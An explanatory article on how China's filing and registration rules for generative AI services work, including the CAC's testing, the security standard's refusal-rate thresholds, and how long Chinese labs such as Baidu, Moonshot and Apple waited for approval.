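# How China's filing rules for generative AI have affected Chinese labs and startups

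## What a company must do before offering generative AI to the public in China

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. A company that wants to offer it to the public in China must first file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. To file (*bei'an*), the company submits documents, lets the authorities test the model, and waits for the CAC's national office to accept the service. A product that only calls a model another company has already filed goes through a lighter procedure, registration (*dengji*), at the CAC's provincial office. Companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

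In July 2023, the CAC and six other central bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English translation: AGORA, 2023), which took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and complete the filing formalities that an earlier regulation prescribes for recommendation algorithms. The assessment appears to concern the content rules in Article 4, which require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes ethnic hatred, or is obscene or false.

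The Interim Measures do not define "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization", but in practice the test covers nearly everything that ordinary people can use. The pseudonymous author Bit Wise writes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that it covers all the usual chatbots and image generators, whether users reach them through a chat window or an API (which lets one company's software use another company's model). Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials had sometimes also included products meant only for business customers. Services that run the model on the user's own device are covered too. 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, a July 2026 notice from the account of Beijing's internet regulator, lists seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence.

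The main exemption from the Interim Measures, in Article 2, covers companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can train a model of any size without filing it, and a bank can run one for its own staff. This distinction between building a model and providing a service later mattered a good deal to labs that publish their models' weights, the trained parameters, for others to download. Selling access by API counts as providing a service under Article 22. The Interim Measures also cover foreign companies. The law firm White & Case reads them as applying to anyone who serves the public in mainland China, wherever the company is incorporated, and Article 20 lets the CAC have non-compliant foreign services blocked by technical means. For violations that no other law penalises, the authorities can warn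 or publicly criticise the provider, order it to correct the violation, and suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious.

### Filing, step by step

Read literally, Article 17 requires little more than the procedure that the CAC created in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what to show a user next. Under those rules, a company can launch its service first and then has ten working days to report its name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. The CAC also set up a second, much harder procedure for generative AI, without issuing a new regulation to describe it. Chinese lawyers call this a "dual registration system".

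The fullest public account of the filing process comes from Bit Wise, who read the official documents and, between April and June 2024, interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through it. The lawyers are anonymous and contradicted one another in places. They also said the procedure kept changing, so the order of events below is typical but can vary.

A company usually starts with the algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. A product aimed at the public then needs the full filing. The company assesses its service against a national standard on security, or hires an outside assessor, and puts together a file containing the self-assessment report, the service agreement for users, the rules that its data labellers followed, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. Under the 2024 version of the standard, three people had to sign an in-house assessment: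 the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the overall safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part.

The company then opens test accounts for the provincial office so that officials can question the model before launch. Some of the lawyers said that the CAC passes this testing to outside agencies, though none could name one. The CAC does not publish the test questions, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to focus on content forbidden for political or other reasons. If the answers do not satisfy the testers, the company fine-tunes the model by training it further on new data and presents it again, which can take several rounds. The national CAC grants acceptance and adds the service to its published list. The regulator stays in contact with the company after launch.

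In interviews, some sources said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said they only forward documents to Beijing. Bit Wise says the practice probably varies by province. The lawyers interviewed also disagreed on whether a company applies for the full filing itself or waits for the CAC to request it.

On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a single online system for filing generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis (its term for AI-made or AI-altered media) and blockchain services, and closed the separate sites for algorithms and blockchain, according to its notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The notice does not change the tests.

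### The scores a model must reach

The security standard sets numerical requirements for the self-assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), in February 2024. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and the startup Zhipu, which are themselves subject to the assessment, were among the organisations that drafted it. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard based on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

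Both versions list the same 31 risks. Eight concern violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion or harming the national image, and nine concern discrimination. The other fourteen cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main figures are also the same in both:

| Item | Threshold |
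|---|---|
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 terms, with a weekly update |
| Bank of general test questions | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks, with a monthly update |
| Safe answers | At least 90% in a sample of 1,000 or more questions |
| Questions the model must refuse | Bank of at least 500; the model refuses at least 95% in a sample of 300 or more |
| Questions the model must not refuse | Bank of at least 500; the model refuses at most 5% in a sample of 300 or more |
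| Training data | At least 96% clean in a hand check of 4,000 items; at least 98% clean in a software check of a tenth of the data |

Much of the tuning work goes into passing two refusal tests with opposing demands. The model must decline at least 285 of a sample of 300 questions it should refuse, and at most 15 of a sample of 300 it should answer. The second group includes questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass both tests by making the model decline anything that touches on politics. The developer has to teach the model to tell apart questions that may look much alike.

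Some of the thresholds are only recommendations. In the 2024 text, provisions with the word "should" do not affect the overall result, and these include the minimum sizes of the keyword list and the 2,000-question bank. A company that misses a binding requirement records it as "partially met" and explains what it has done or plans to do instead. Under TC260's document, no score leads to automatic approval or refusal, so the decision stays with the CAC.

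The 2025 standard moved most of these figures into an appendix marked "for reference" but kept the 90% rate for safe answers in the main text. It also added requirements. Question banks must now cover every kind of output and every language that the service supports, which adds work for a company whose product generates video as well as text, or works in English as well as Chinese. Models that run on a device now need keyword screening on the device itself, safety logs and regular updates. But the standard dropped two clauses of the 2024 document. One required companies to assess the supply chain of their chips and software. The other required any provider building on a third party's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) to use one that its developer had filed.

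### One tutoring app, three procedures

If a startup wants to offer a tutoring app to schoolchildren across China, the procedure it must follow depends on how it obtains the app's language model.

The easiest option is to pay for API access to a filed model. The app then needs only registration with the provincial office, and it must show the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product page. Two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, 朱 and 吕 (2026), write in *企业AI备案了吗？* that many companies believe they don't need to do even this. They describe a company that added a filed model to its product by API and assumed that the developer's filing covered it. Local inspectors disagreed and made the company correct the problem. In the lawyers' view, a company can ordinarily write instructions for the model, connect it to a library of textbooks or set the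 format of its answers and still need only registration.

If the startup instead runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers, it becomes the model's provider and should expect the full filing, with its own question banks, keyword list and test accounts. Under the 2024 standard it would also have failed the clause on foundation models, however well its model scored. That clause is gone, but 朱 and 吕, writing in August 2026, still say a startup in this position must file. Both versions of the standard make one concession for specialised models. They may leave subjects outside their field out of the bank of questions they must answer, provided those subjects go into the bank of questions they must refuse. A mathematics tutor that doesn't cover Chinese history, for example, must reliably refuse questions about it.

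It is unclear whether the startup must file if it heavily fine-tunes a filed model, for example by training it on a large collection of marked exam papers until it behaves quite differently. 朱 and 吕 think that substantial retraining points towards filing, because the startup no longer simply calls the filed model and now controls a model of its own. They would look at whether the weights have changed, whether the model's abilities have changed in substance, who controls it and who answers for its output. But they add that no public rule sets how much fine-tuning requires a filing instead of a registration. A startup that wants to improve its tutor with a modest amount of extra training will probably have to ask its provincial office.

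Other rules apply whichever route a company takes. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, lists a duty to label AI-generated content, in force since September 2025. It also lists separate measures, in force since July 2026, for services that simulate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Those measures would not cover a plain study assistant, but they might cover a tutor that poses as a child's friend.

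In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses in AI applications, with missing filings and registrations among its first targets. 朱 and 吕 cite a count of more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents dealt with in the first phase. That count covers every kind of violation, so it isn't a measure of how many had skipped a required filing or registration.

### Licence or registration

Specialists have disagreed about whether this requirement works more like a registration or a licence. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy quoted in Bit Wise, says regulators turned a registration into something like a licence by "withholding their official acceptance of registrations until they felt satisfied" with the models' safety. Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, writes in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that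 the requirement had loosened since late 2023, and that many firms were "merely required to register their security assessment filings with local offices" of the CAC. Zhang takes this as a sign that Beijing was putting growth ahead of control, and also points to the first approvals, which came two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect.

Zhang and Sheehan disagree less than the quotations suggest. Elsewhere in the same article, Zhang calls the original rule a "licensing requirement", one that no other country had imposed. Their disagreement is therefore about what happened after late 2023. For that period, Zhang relies on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023. Bit Wise's interviews took place several months later, with lawyers who had handled filings themselves. These lawyers described officials testing models before launch and sending companies back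 to retune them. This is strong evidence for Sheehan's reading in the case of a public chatbot that runs on a company's own model, though the lawyers are anonymous and Sheehan commented on a draft of the Bit Wise article.

Zhang's informants described a step completed at a local office without a decision from Beijing. They may have meant something like the registration that now applies to apps built on filed models. If so, both accounts are correct, each for a different group of companies. However, 朱 and 吕 treat registration as something to complete before launch, not as a notice given afterward.

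Formally, filing is not a licence. Article 23 of the Interim Measures deals separately with services that need an administrative permit under other laws. The difference affects what happens when a model falls short. One of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said a company can't really fail a filing, because it can adjust the model and try again, though some may repeat this for a long time. The CAC publishes only the services it has accepted, so there is no public count of the companies that are still waiting or have given up.

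## 2023: finished chatbots wait for permission to open

The first companies to wait had unveiled their chatbots before the government finished writing the rules. Baidu, China's leading online search company, unveiled Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and began testing it with invited users. The CAC published its draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April, the same day that Alibaba unveiled its model Tongyi Qianwen. Ernie Bot opened to everyone on 31 August, 168 days after Baidu unveiled it. Tongyi Qianwen opened on 13 September, after 155 days.

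Other companies waited much less time, as the table shows. Most of the dates for the August group come from KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023), a translation of reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Alibaba's dates come from Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement (2023) and Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023). The filing date for Kimi, the chatbot from the startup Moonshot AI, comes from the company's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026), and its test month and opening date come from the Wikipedia article *Kimi (chatbot)*. Where only the month of the first showing is known, the last column gives the shortest and longest possible wait.

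| Company and product | First shown or tested (2023) | Filing accepted | Opened to the public (2023) | Days from showing to opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Ernie Bot | 16 March | 30–31 August 2023 | 31 August | 168 |
| Alibaba, Tongyi Qianwen | 11 April | No exact date found | 13 September | 155 |
| SenseTime, SenseChat | April | 30–31 August 2023 | 31 August | 123–152 |
| Baichuan | June (first model) | 30–31 August 2023 | 31 August | 62–91 |
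| ByteDance, Doubao | 17 August | 30–31 August 2023 | 31 August | 14 |
| Zhipu, ChatGLM | No date found for the chatbot | 30–31 August 2023 | 31 August | Unknown |
| MiniMax, ABAB | No date found | 30–31 August 2023 | No separate date found | Unknown |
| Moonshot, Kimi | October | 3 November 2023 | 16 November | 16–46 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek Chat | Late November | No date found; before April 2025 | Late November, as a test | None visible |

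These waits are not strictly comparable. Baichuan's wait is counted from the release of a model for developers, because the company had no public chatbot in June. DeepSeek called its first chatbot an alpha test, but VentureBeat reported that users could sign in on the web. VentureBeat also reported a user's complaint that the chatbot withdrew its answers to questions about China, so DeepSeek was apparently already filtering content. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) describes the earliest official record of DeepSeek's filing, a list of services filed by 31 March 2025. DeepSeek may have filed long before that date, or it may have run the test for a time without filing.

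### Eight companies or eleven

News of the first approvals came late on 30 August, from the companies and from unnamed people familiar with the decision. Baidu announced at about 11 p.m. that Ernie Bot was open and immediately put the app up for download. The CAC did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, according to *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (Bloomberg, 2023).

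Eleven organisations had probably been cleared by the end of August, though some reports count only the eight in Beijing and Shanghai. Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists five from Beijing (Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu, Baichuan and the Chinese Academy of Sciences) and three from Shanghai (SenseTime, MiniMax and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory). Other reports, such as Global Times' *China approves first batch of AI language models* (2023), also count Tencent and Huawei, both based in Shenzhen, and iFlytek, a speech-technology company from Hefei. Cheyenne Dong, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, cites a Beijing newspaper that described these three as preparing to launch, but iFlytek said on 31 August that it was in the first batch, according to China Daily (2023).

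Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, was in neither count. Its cloud unit said on 31 August that it had filed Tongyi Qianwen and was waiting to launch. It expected "relevant local departments" to release the first list within a week, but opened the model 13 days later. Nobody has publicly explained the gap. Companies file through provincial offices, so Zhejiang province may have processed Alibaba's filing on a different timetable, but no source confirms this. Later accounts include Alibaba in the first group. Pandaily's *Alibaba Cloud’s Qwen-VL Officially Opens to the Whole Society Today* says it passed in the "initial batch", though the article seems to confuse Tongyi Qianwen with another Alibaba model.

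### Invitations, business customers and a purge of the App Store

By the end of August, Chinese developers had launched almost 80 language models with more than a billion parameters, Yicai reported, but before approval they could test them only with small groups of users. Companies offered access by invitation while they waited. Alibaba said more than 200,000 businesses and organisations applied to try Tongyi Qianwen within a month. These tests gave developers some feedback, but from far fewer people than a public launch would have reached.

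Companies could still sell AI products to businesses. A Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah said these products did not need prior approval, and Bloomberg described them as under less scrutiny. Alibaba worked with partners including the phone maker Oppo and Zhejiang University on applications or on the partners' own models. Zhipu offered its models through a developer platform, and in August Baichuan announced a 53-billion-parameter model for corporate users. Large companies could also use their models in their existing businesses. Alibaba said in April that it would build Tongyi Qianwen into its businesses, and by late August it was adding a ChatGPT-like assistant to its meeting and messaging apps. Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023) reported in October that Baidu had done the same with search, maps and file-sharing, but it does not specify which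 of these features came before the chatbot's public opening. Startups without a search engine or shopping site had fewer places to use their models.

Small app developers fared worse. On 1 August, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred apps offering ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese store. Apple told developers that the apps "include content that is illegal in China" (Shen, *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*). According to TechNode (2023), Apple said it acted on government orders. Some of the removed apps ran on ChatGPT and others on Chinese models. One of them, ChatGAi Plus, had ranked ninth among the store's paid apps.

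Apple's notice, however, cited the deep synthesis rules in force since January, not the new filing duty. It told developers to obtain a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a different body from the CAC. The removals were part of the same tightening of control over chatbots, but they are weak evidence of the burden that filing itself imposed. iFlytek's Spark app was among those removed, but it was back the next morning after what iFlytek called an update.

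### Baidu's first day

Baidu's shares rose by as much as 4.8% in Hong Kong on 31 August but gave back more than half of that gain to close up 2.12%, at HK$139.40. SenseTime's rose by as much as 7.3% that day. Investors evidently saw some value in permission to open, although the approvals were not a complete surprise.

Ernie Bot topped Apple's Chinese chart of free apps within 12 hours. The analytics firm Qimai counted 313,610 downloads from Apple's store that day and 2.4 million from Android stores, according to Jiang (2023), in *Baidu’s Ernie Bot generative AI service received 33 million questions*. Baidu said the chatbot answered more than 33.42 million questions in its first 24 hours. According to Pandaily's *Baidu ERNIE Bot Answers 33.42 Million Questions on the 1st Opening Day*, the company also claimed more than a million daily users within 19 hours of the app's release. Jiang found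 that Ernie Bot could not respond to some queries and did not always answer fairly.

WeChat and other established apps "soon" overtook Ernie Bot on the chart, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune from October, which doesn't give a date. But Ernie Bot's user count kept growing. Baidu claimed 45 million users by mid-October, and its chief technology officer put the figure above 100 million in December, according to Republic World (2024). Neither report gives the number of regular users.

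### How much of the wait the rules caused

The authorities were already limiting companies to small tests before August, when the Interim Measures took effect, according to Reuters and Yicai. Counting only the days when the Measures were in force therefore understates how long regulation delayed the chatbots. That count gives about four weeks for Alibaba and about two for Baidu, the last 16 days of Ernie Bot's 168-day wait. Neither Reuters nor Yicai names the rule behind the earlier limit. It can't have been the algorithm filing alone, because Ernie Bot's algorithm was on the CAC's list of 41 filed deep synthesis algorithms, published on 20 June, and Baidu still kept the chatbot closed for another 72 days.

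The timing of the launches also suggests that the regulator caused the wait. Baidu, SenseTime, Zhipu and Baichuan had started at different times and had very different resources, yet they all opened their chatbots on the same day, within hours of the approvals. Four products are unlikely to have become ready on the same date by chance. But this shows only that they were ready by late August, and some may have become ready shortly before then.

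Ernie Bot was probably not ready in March. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, introduced it with a scripted video instead of a live demonstration, and Baidu later upgraded the underlying model to version 3.5. In June the company said that Ernie surpassed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chatbot in general abilities. If that was right, Baidu had a competitive product two to three months before it could open it to the public, which is a reasonable estimate of the delay the authorities caused. The estimate relies on Baidu's own assessment of its model and doesn't account for the cost of serving millions of users while US export controls restricted access to the best chips.

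Whether a chatbot was ready also depended partly on regulation. Baidu may have spent some of its months of work on Ernie Bot tuning the chatbot's answers on forbidden political subjects, but no public record separates that work from ordinary development.

The estimate differs for other companies. Alibaba said on 31 August that its filing was complete, so at least the last 13 days of its wait appear to have been spent waiting for officials. ByteDance's visible wait was two weeks, but it began its outside test of Doubao only two days after the Interim Measures took effect and may have held the test back until the rules were settled. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won approval for its Taichu service before introducing it, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Thirteen days passed between Moonshot's filing and its public release, and the filing rules do not obviously explain the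 gap.

iFlytek is the awkward case. It launched Spark on 29 June, and the app was available in Apple's store until the August purge, about two months before the first approvals. Either the limit on public tests was looser than the press reports suggest, or officials did not apply it evenly.

### Whether going first paid off

In August 2023 many people expected early approval to matter. Li said opening Ernie Bot would bring in a mass of feedback from real users and let Baidu improve it much faster. Kai Wang, an analyst at Morningstar, told Reuters that the approved companies had "an early mover advantage" in fine-tuning their products. Dong thought a head start might matter more because the consumer chatbots were so similar.

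The early group had the public market largely to itself for about two months, and dozens of rivals had joined it within four. Eleven more products passed on 4 November, among them Kimi and models from Meituan and Ant Group, and another 14 passed in late January, according to TMTPost's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024). The press was then counting just over 40 approved models, but *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports that the CAC's own figure was 64 by December 2023.

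Kimi is the best example of a later arrival that caught up. It opened 77 days after Ernie Bot, rose to the top of Apple's download chart and at one point passed WeChat and Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app. By October 2024 it had more than 36 million monthly users, according to *Kimi Garners 36 Million MAUs* (Sun, 2024). The investor research site Sacra estimates that Kimi's monthly audience fell by 55%, to about 9 million, by the end of 2025 as DeepSeek gained users. Sacra's figures imply an earlier audience of about 20 million, well below Sun's number, so the two probably counted users differently, but it is clear enough that Kimi lost users.

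The press lists don't include DeepSeek in either the August or the November group. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 its app displaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded in Apple's US store. Filing in China gave no company a head start abroad, but Sacra's account suggests that DeepSeek also took users from Kimi, whose maker had filed well over a year earlier.

Some of the first eight may still have benefited in a lasting way. Baidu gained tens of millions of users in its first weeks, but testing for a lasting benefit would require comparable figures for Doubao and the rest over several years. A lead of two or three months was too short to protect Baidu from Kimi, or Kimi from DeepSeek. Model quality, marketing money and existing apps that could reach users probably mattered more than the order in which the CAC accepted the filings.

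## From 2024: the cost of filing and startups' dependence on filed models

By 2024 it mattered little which company had filed first, but every new public service still had to go through the filing procedure. Startups had to do this with far smaller staffs and budgets than Baidu or Alibaba.

### What the work consists of

Much of the cost is staff time. In *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, a late-2023 article for ChinaTalk, the anonymous writer L-squared cites a news report that put the procedure at two to three months and described an employee who was in touch with regulators almost three times a week. L-squared also interviewed an employee who was handling the registration for a business-software company in Beijing and who said officials were still not clear about what they wanted.

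A company also has to write its test material. The security standard's minimums, not all of them binding, total 3,000 questions and 10,000 blocked terms. The company then has to retune its model. The lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise in 2024 described repeated rounds of retuning, but the article gives no typical number.

Companies also pay outside suppliers for screening software and advice. A public chatbot needs software that screens what users ask and what the model answers, and L-squared thought most firms would have to rent it from a giant such as Baidu or Tencent, because reliable screening is hard to build. Some companies also hire consultants. L-squared describes a video advertisement in which one consultant acts out a developer's despair at the paperwork. By January 2026 a Beijing team had compiled a five-part guide to filing, 智情日参's *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, which covers common difficulties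 and mistakes. None of these sources gives a price for the screening or the advice, so the evidence is much better on time than on money.

### Two months, or four, or more

In late February 2026, Beijing officials said at a press conference that one-on-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They said they had helped 54 models through filing and 43 products through registration.

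Beijing's average is not much shorter than the two to three months that L-squared reported in 2023, but the two figures probably describe different procedures. Beijing's average is for the full filing of large models, while L-squared was writing mainly about the algorithm filing, which is easier. If both figures are right, a company in Beijing now completes the harder procedure about as fast as companies completed the easier one in 2023. The easier filing was already taking well over its official limit, which L-squared gives as thirty days.

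The office that supplied Beijing's average also takes credit for it, and GMT8 Press does not report when the count starts. If it starts when officials receive a complete file, it leaves out the time a company spends preparing questions and tuning its model. Companies outside Beijing may also wait longer, since the guidance was specific to Beijing.

The shorter average is consistent with a promise by the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, who said in August 2024 that it would "optimize the filing process for large models, reduce compliance costs for enterprises", as Bit Wise reports. One of the lawyers had said that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering limiting the thorough procedure to high-risk models. That does not seem to have happened. In October 2026, the models that had recently passed the full filing included one that answers shipyard engineers' questions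 about building and repairing ships, according to 南都大数据研究院 (2026), in *场景够密，服务够近！备案大模型企业何以扎根广东*.

### Large companies and small ones

Officials have tested large and small developers alike. On 17 July 2024 Ryan McMorrow and Tina Hu of the Financial Times reported that the CAC had made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and another startup, 01.AI, take part in a mandatory review. Their article, which Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes, relied on several unnamed people involved in the process. The models had to answer a series of questions, many of them about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. Officials also examined training data and safety procedures. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a CAC team had come to the office and that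 passing took several months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*

These sources are anonymous, but their account agrees with the one Bit Wise's lawyers gave of the same months. It also suggests that labs go through review more than once. ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot had all opened chatbots in 2023, so the 2024 reviews presumably concerned newer models or were repeat checks. L-squared points out that an October 2023 draft of the security standard directed providers to repeat the assessment and register again after every important upgrade. For a lab that releases several models a year, having to repeat the process could matter more than the length of any one review.

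The same tests plausibly burden a company with twenty employees more than one with twenty thousand, but the only count by company size is weak evidence for this. L-squared found that large firms were the biggest group on the CAC's lists of deep synthesis algorithms from June and August 2023, at 40% of firms. L-squared calls this "a shallow analysis". The sizes came from an automated classification by Qichacha, a company database, with ten corrections by hand. The lists also leave out unsuccessful applicants. Large technology firms probably had more algorithms to file, so they could be the biggest group even if the filing system did not favour them.

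Large companies also have more to lose after they pass. L-squared mentions that iFlytek's shares fell 10% when its study tablet described Mao Zedong as "narrow-minded".

Companies quoted from Guangdong in 2026 sounded much more positive about filing. At an event in Guangzhou on 16 October, a manager at the robot maker UBTech said the province had turned filing from a regulatory procedure into a public service, with clearer rules and more attentive help. A co-founder of one smaller firm and the general manager of another also praised the local help, according to 南都大数据研究院. But a joint laboratory that helps companies with filing held the event, and one of the chief executives quoted had come to collect a filing certificate. Executives from Honor, a phone maker, and CVTE, which makes interactive displays, spoke mostly about Guangdong's supply chain. Companies whose filings had stalled were unlikely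 to be among the speakers. The laboratory does offer help, though, and has opened service points in Zhuhai, Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Shantou since 2025.

Drawing on the Financial Times report, Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) went much further, suggesting that the demands of China's political system could do more than US chip controls to tip the AI race towards America. Six months later DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's US store, so the burden of filing had not kept Chinese labs from competing abroad. L-squared had been more careful, saying it was unclear how much of the gap between Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-4 came from compliance rather than other causes, such as talent.

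### Why startups build on filed models

Most startups can't afford to train a large model from scratch, with or without a filing rule, but the rule narrowed the choice of models they could build on. The October 2023 draft barred foundation models that had not passed the Chinese procedure, and L-squared expected foreign developers not to apply. A Chinese startup with a public product therefore had to use a domestic model, and the best of these were weaker than GPT-4 at the time.

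L-squared described three ways to do that. The startup could pay for a closed model, use an open one such as Baichuan-13B unmodified and accept weaker performance, or fine-tune an open one, which improved the product but meant explaining the fine-tuning to regulators. The current standard no longer bans unfiled foundation models, but foreign models are still not an easy alternative. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the CAC tends to review products more cautiously if they rely on foreign online services.

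In January 2026, about 74% of Beijing's 348 filed or registered products relied on a model that had already been filed. The city had 201 filed models, and companies had made 109 of them by fine-tuning an already filed model, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Developers had built the other 92 independently. The remaining 147 products were registered apps, which by definition call a filed model. The 74% figure may overstate dependence on other companies, because some of the 109 may be new versions of a developer's own model.

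It is still unclear how much fine-tuning requires a new filing, but in Beijing alone, 109 fine-tuned models have gone through the full procedure. The companies behind them still had to file even though their base models were already filed, but using those models saved them the cost of training a foundation model. It probably also made the tests easier, since the original developers had already tuned the models to pass them.

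A startup that only calls a filed model avoids most of this work, but it pays for use and has little control over which questions the model won't answer or when the developer changes it. Its competitors can also rent the same model.

Companies that can rent out a filed model gain from the rules, especially large ones that can sell content screening with it. Their customers include large companies such as Mercedes-Benz, whose in-car assistant uses ByteDance's model. The assistant became the first model from a foreign-invested company to pass the filing in Beijing, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Mercedes-Benz went through national review itself, even though ByteDance's model was already filed.

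### Seven phone assistants and Apple's long wait

In July 2026 the CAC accepted seven phone services, from Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Samsung and ZTE. According to *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应* (陈, 张 and colleagues, 2026), OPPO called its filing a routine compliance step, and Xiaomi stressed that its MiMo models were its own work. ZTE's entry, a model for its Nubia phones, carries the name of ByteDance's Doubao, as 新浪网's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026) shows. A company with its own AI laboratory could file its own model, but Apple needed a Chinese partner.

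Apple had reason to look for a Chinese partner. Apple World Today reported a senior CAC official's remark that approval would be "simple and straightforward" for foreign device makers that used Chinese models already approved. Others faced a long and difficult process. Apple chose Alibaba as its main partner and gave Baidu a smaller role, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026).

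The process still took more than a year. Apple and Alibaba submitted several jointly developed products to the CAC in early 2025, but the applications had stalled by June amid trade tensions between the United States and China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025). The CAC completed the filing on 8 July 2026, according to 快科技's *国行苹果智能过审！* (2026).

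Apple's filing number may also indicate how long its filing took. It contains the digits 20250616, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). These digits are probably a date, because the number for Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen ends in 20230901, which would be twelve days before that chatbot opened. If Apple's date is the day Shanghai took up the application, the filing took almost 13 months from then, compared with the two-month average that Beijing reports for its own companies.

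Chinese users had to wait longer still. Tate (2026) noted in mid-October, in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*, that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, was missing from mainland China nearly two years after its launch elsewhere. Apple opened a test version to developers on 4 November and planned the full release for December, about 26 months after the first launch abroad. Filing can account for at most about a year and a half of that, because Apple first had to find a partner, and another four months passed between the July acceptance and the developer test. During those four months, the industry ministry published an updated network licence for Apple's folding iPhone, listing the filing numbers of three models, one from Apple and two from Alibaba. Filings for iPads and Mac laptops followed in November, according to 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大*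 (2026).

Apple's case shows that partnering with the owner of a filed model did not guarantee speed, at least for an American company during a trade dispute. It does not quite disprove the CAC official's remark, because Apple did more than call an approved model. Apple reportedly trained its own language model for China with Alibaba's support, and a subsidiary in Shanghai filed the service.

The arrangement gives Alibaba a way to reach iPhone users across China. *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Siri can pass some requests to Alibaba's Qwen model, and that users can have Qwen write text or identify what their camera is pointed at. Users must agree before Apple sends anything to Qwen, and they can sign in with a Qwen account. Alibaba says it will not train its models on these exchanges.

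### What the tallies can show

The CAC's totals have grown quickly. The August 2024 figure comes from Bit Wise, those for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and those for early 2026 from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and 朱 and 吕. The last two rows use the CAC's latest notice. Addition or subtraction gives the totals for December 2024, February 2026 and August 2026, and each monthly rate covers the time since the row above.

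| End of month | Filed in total | Registered in total | New filings per month | New registrations per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 (date in month not given) | 190 | No figure found | – | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 | – | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | 37 | 28 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 | 24 | 23 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 36 | 25 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 61 | 50 |
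| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 67 | 112 |

These figures show that the authorities can now handle far more filings than in 2024. At its autumn 2026 rate, the CAC was accepting more services every three months than it had in the whole first year of the regime. Registration has also become more common than filing, with companies completing 520 registrations and 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026.

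The CAC's lists are much less useful for measuring the burden on each company. The CAC does not publish failed or abandoned filings, so nobody can work out a pass rate or an average wait from the lists. Quick approvals for a few applicants and slow approvals for many could produce the same totals. The lists also count services, and one company may have several.

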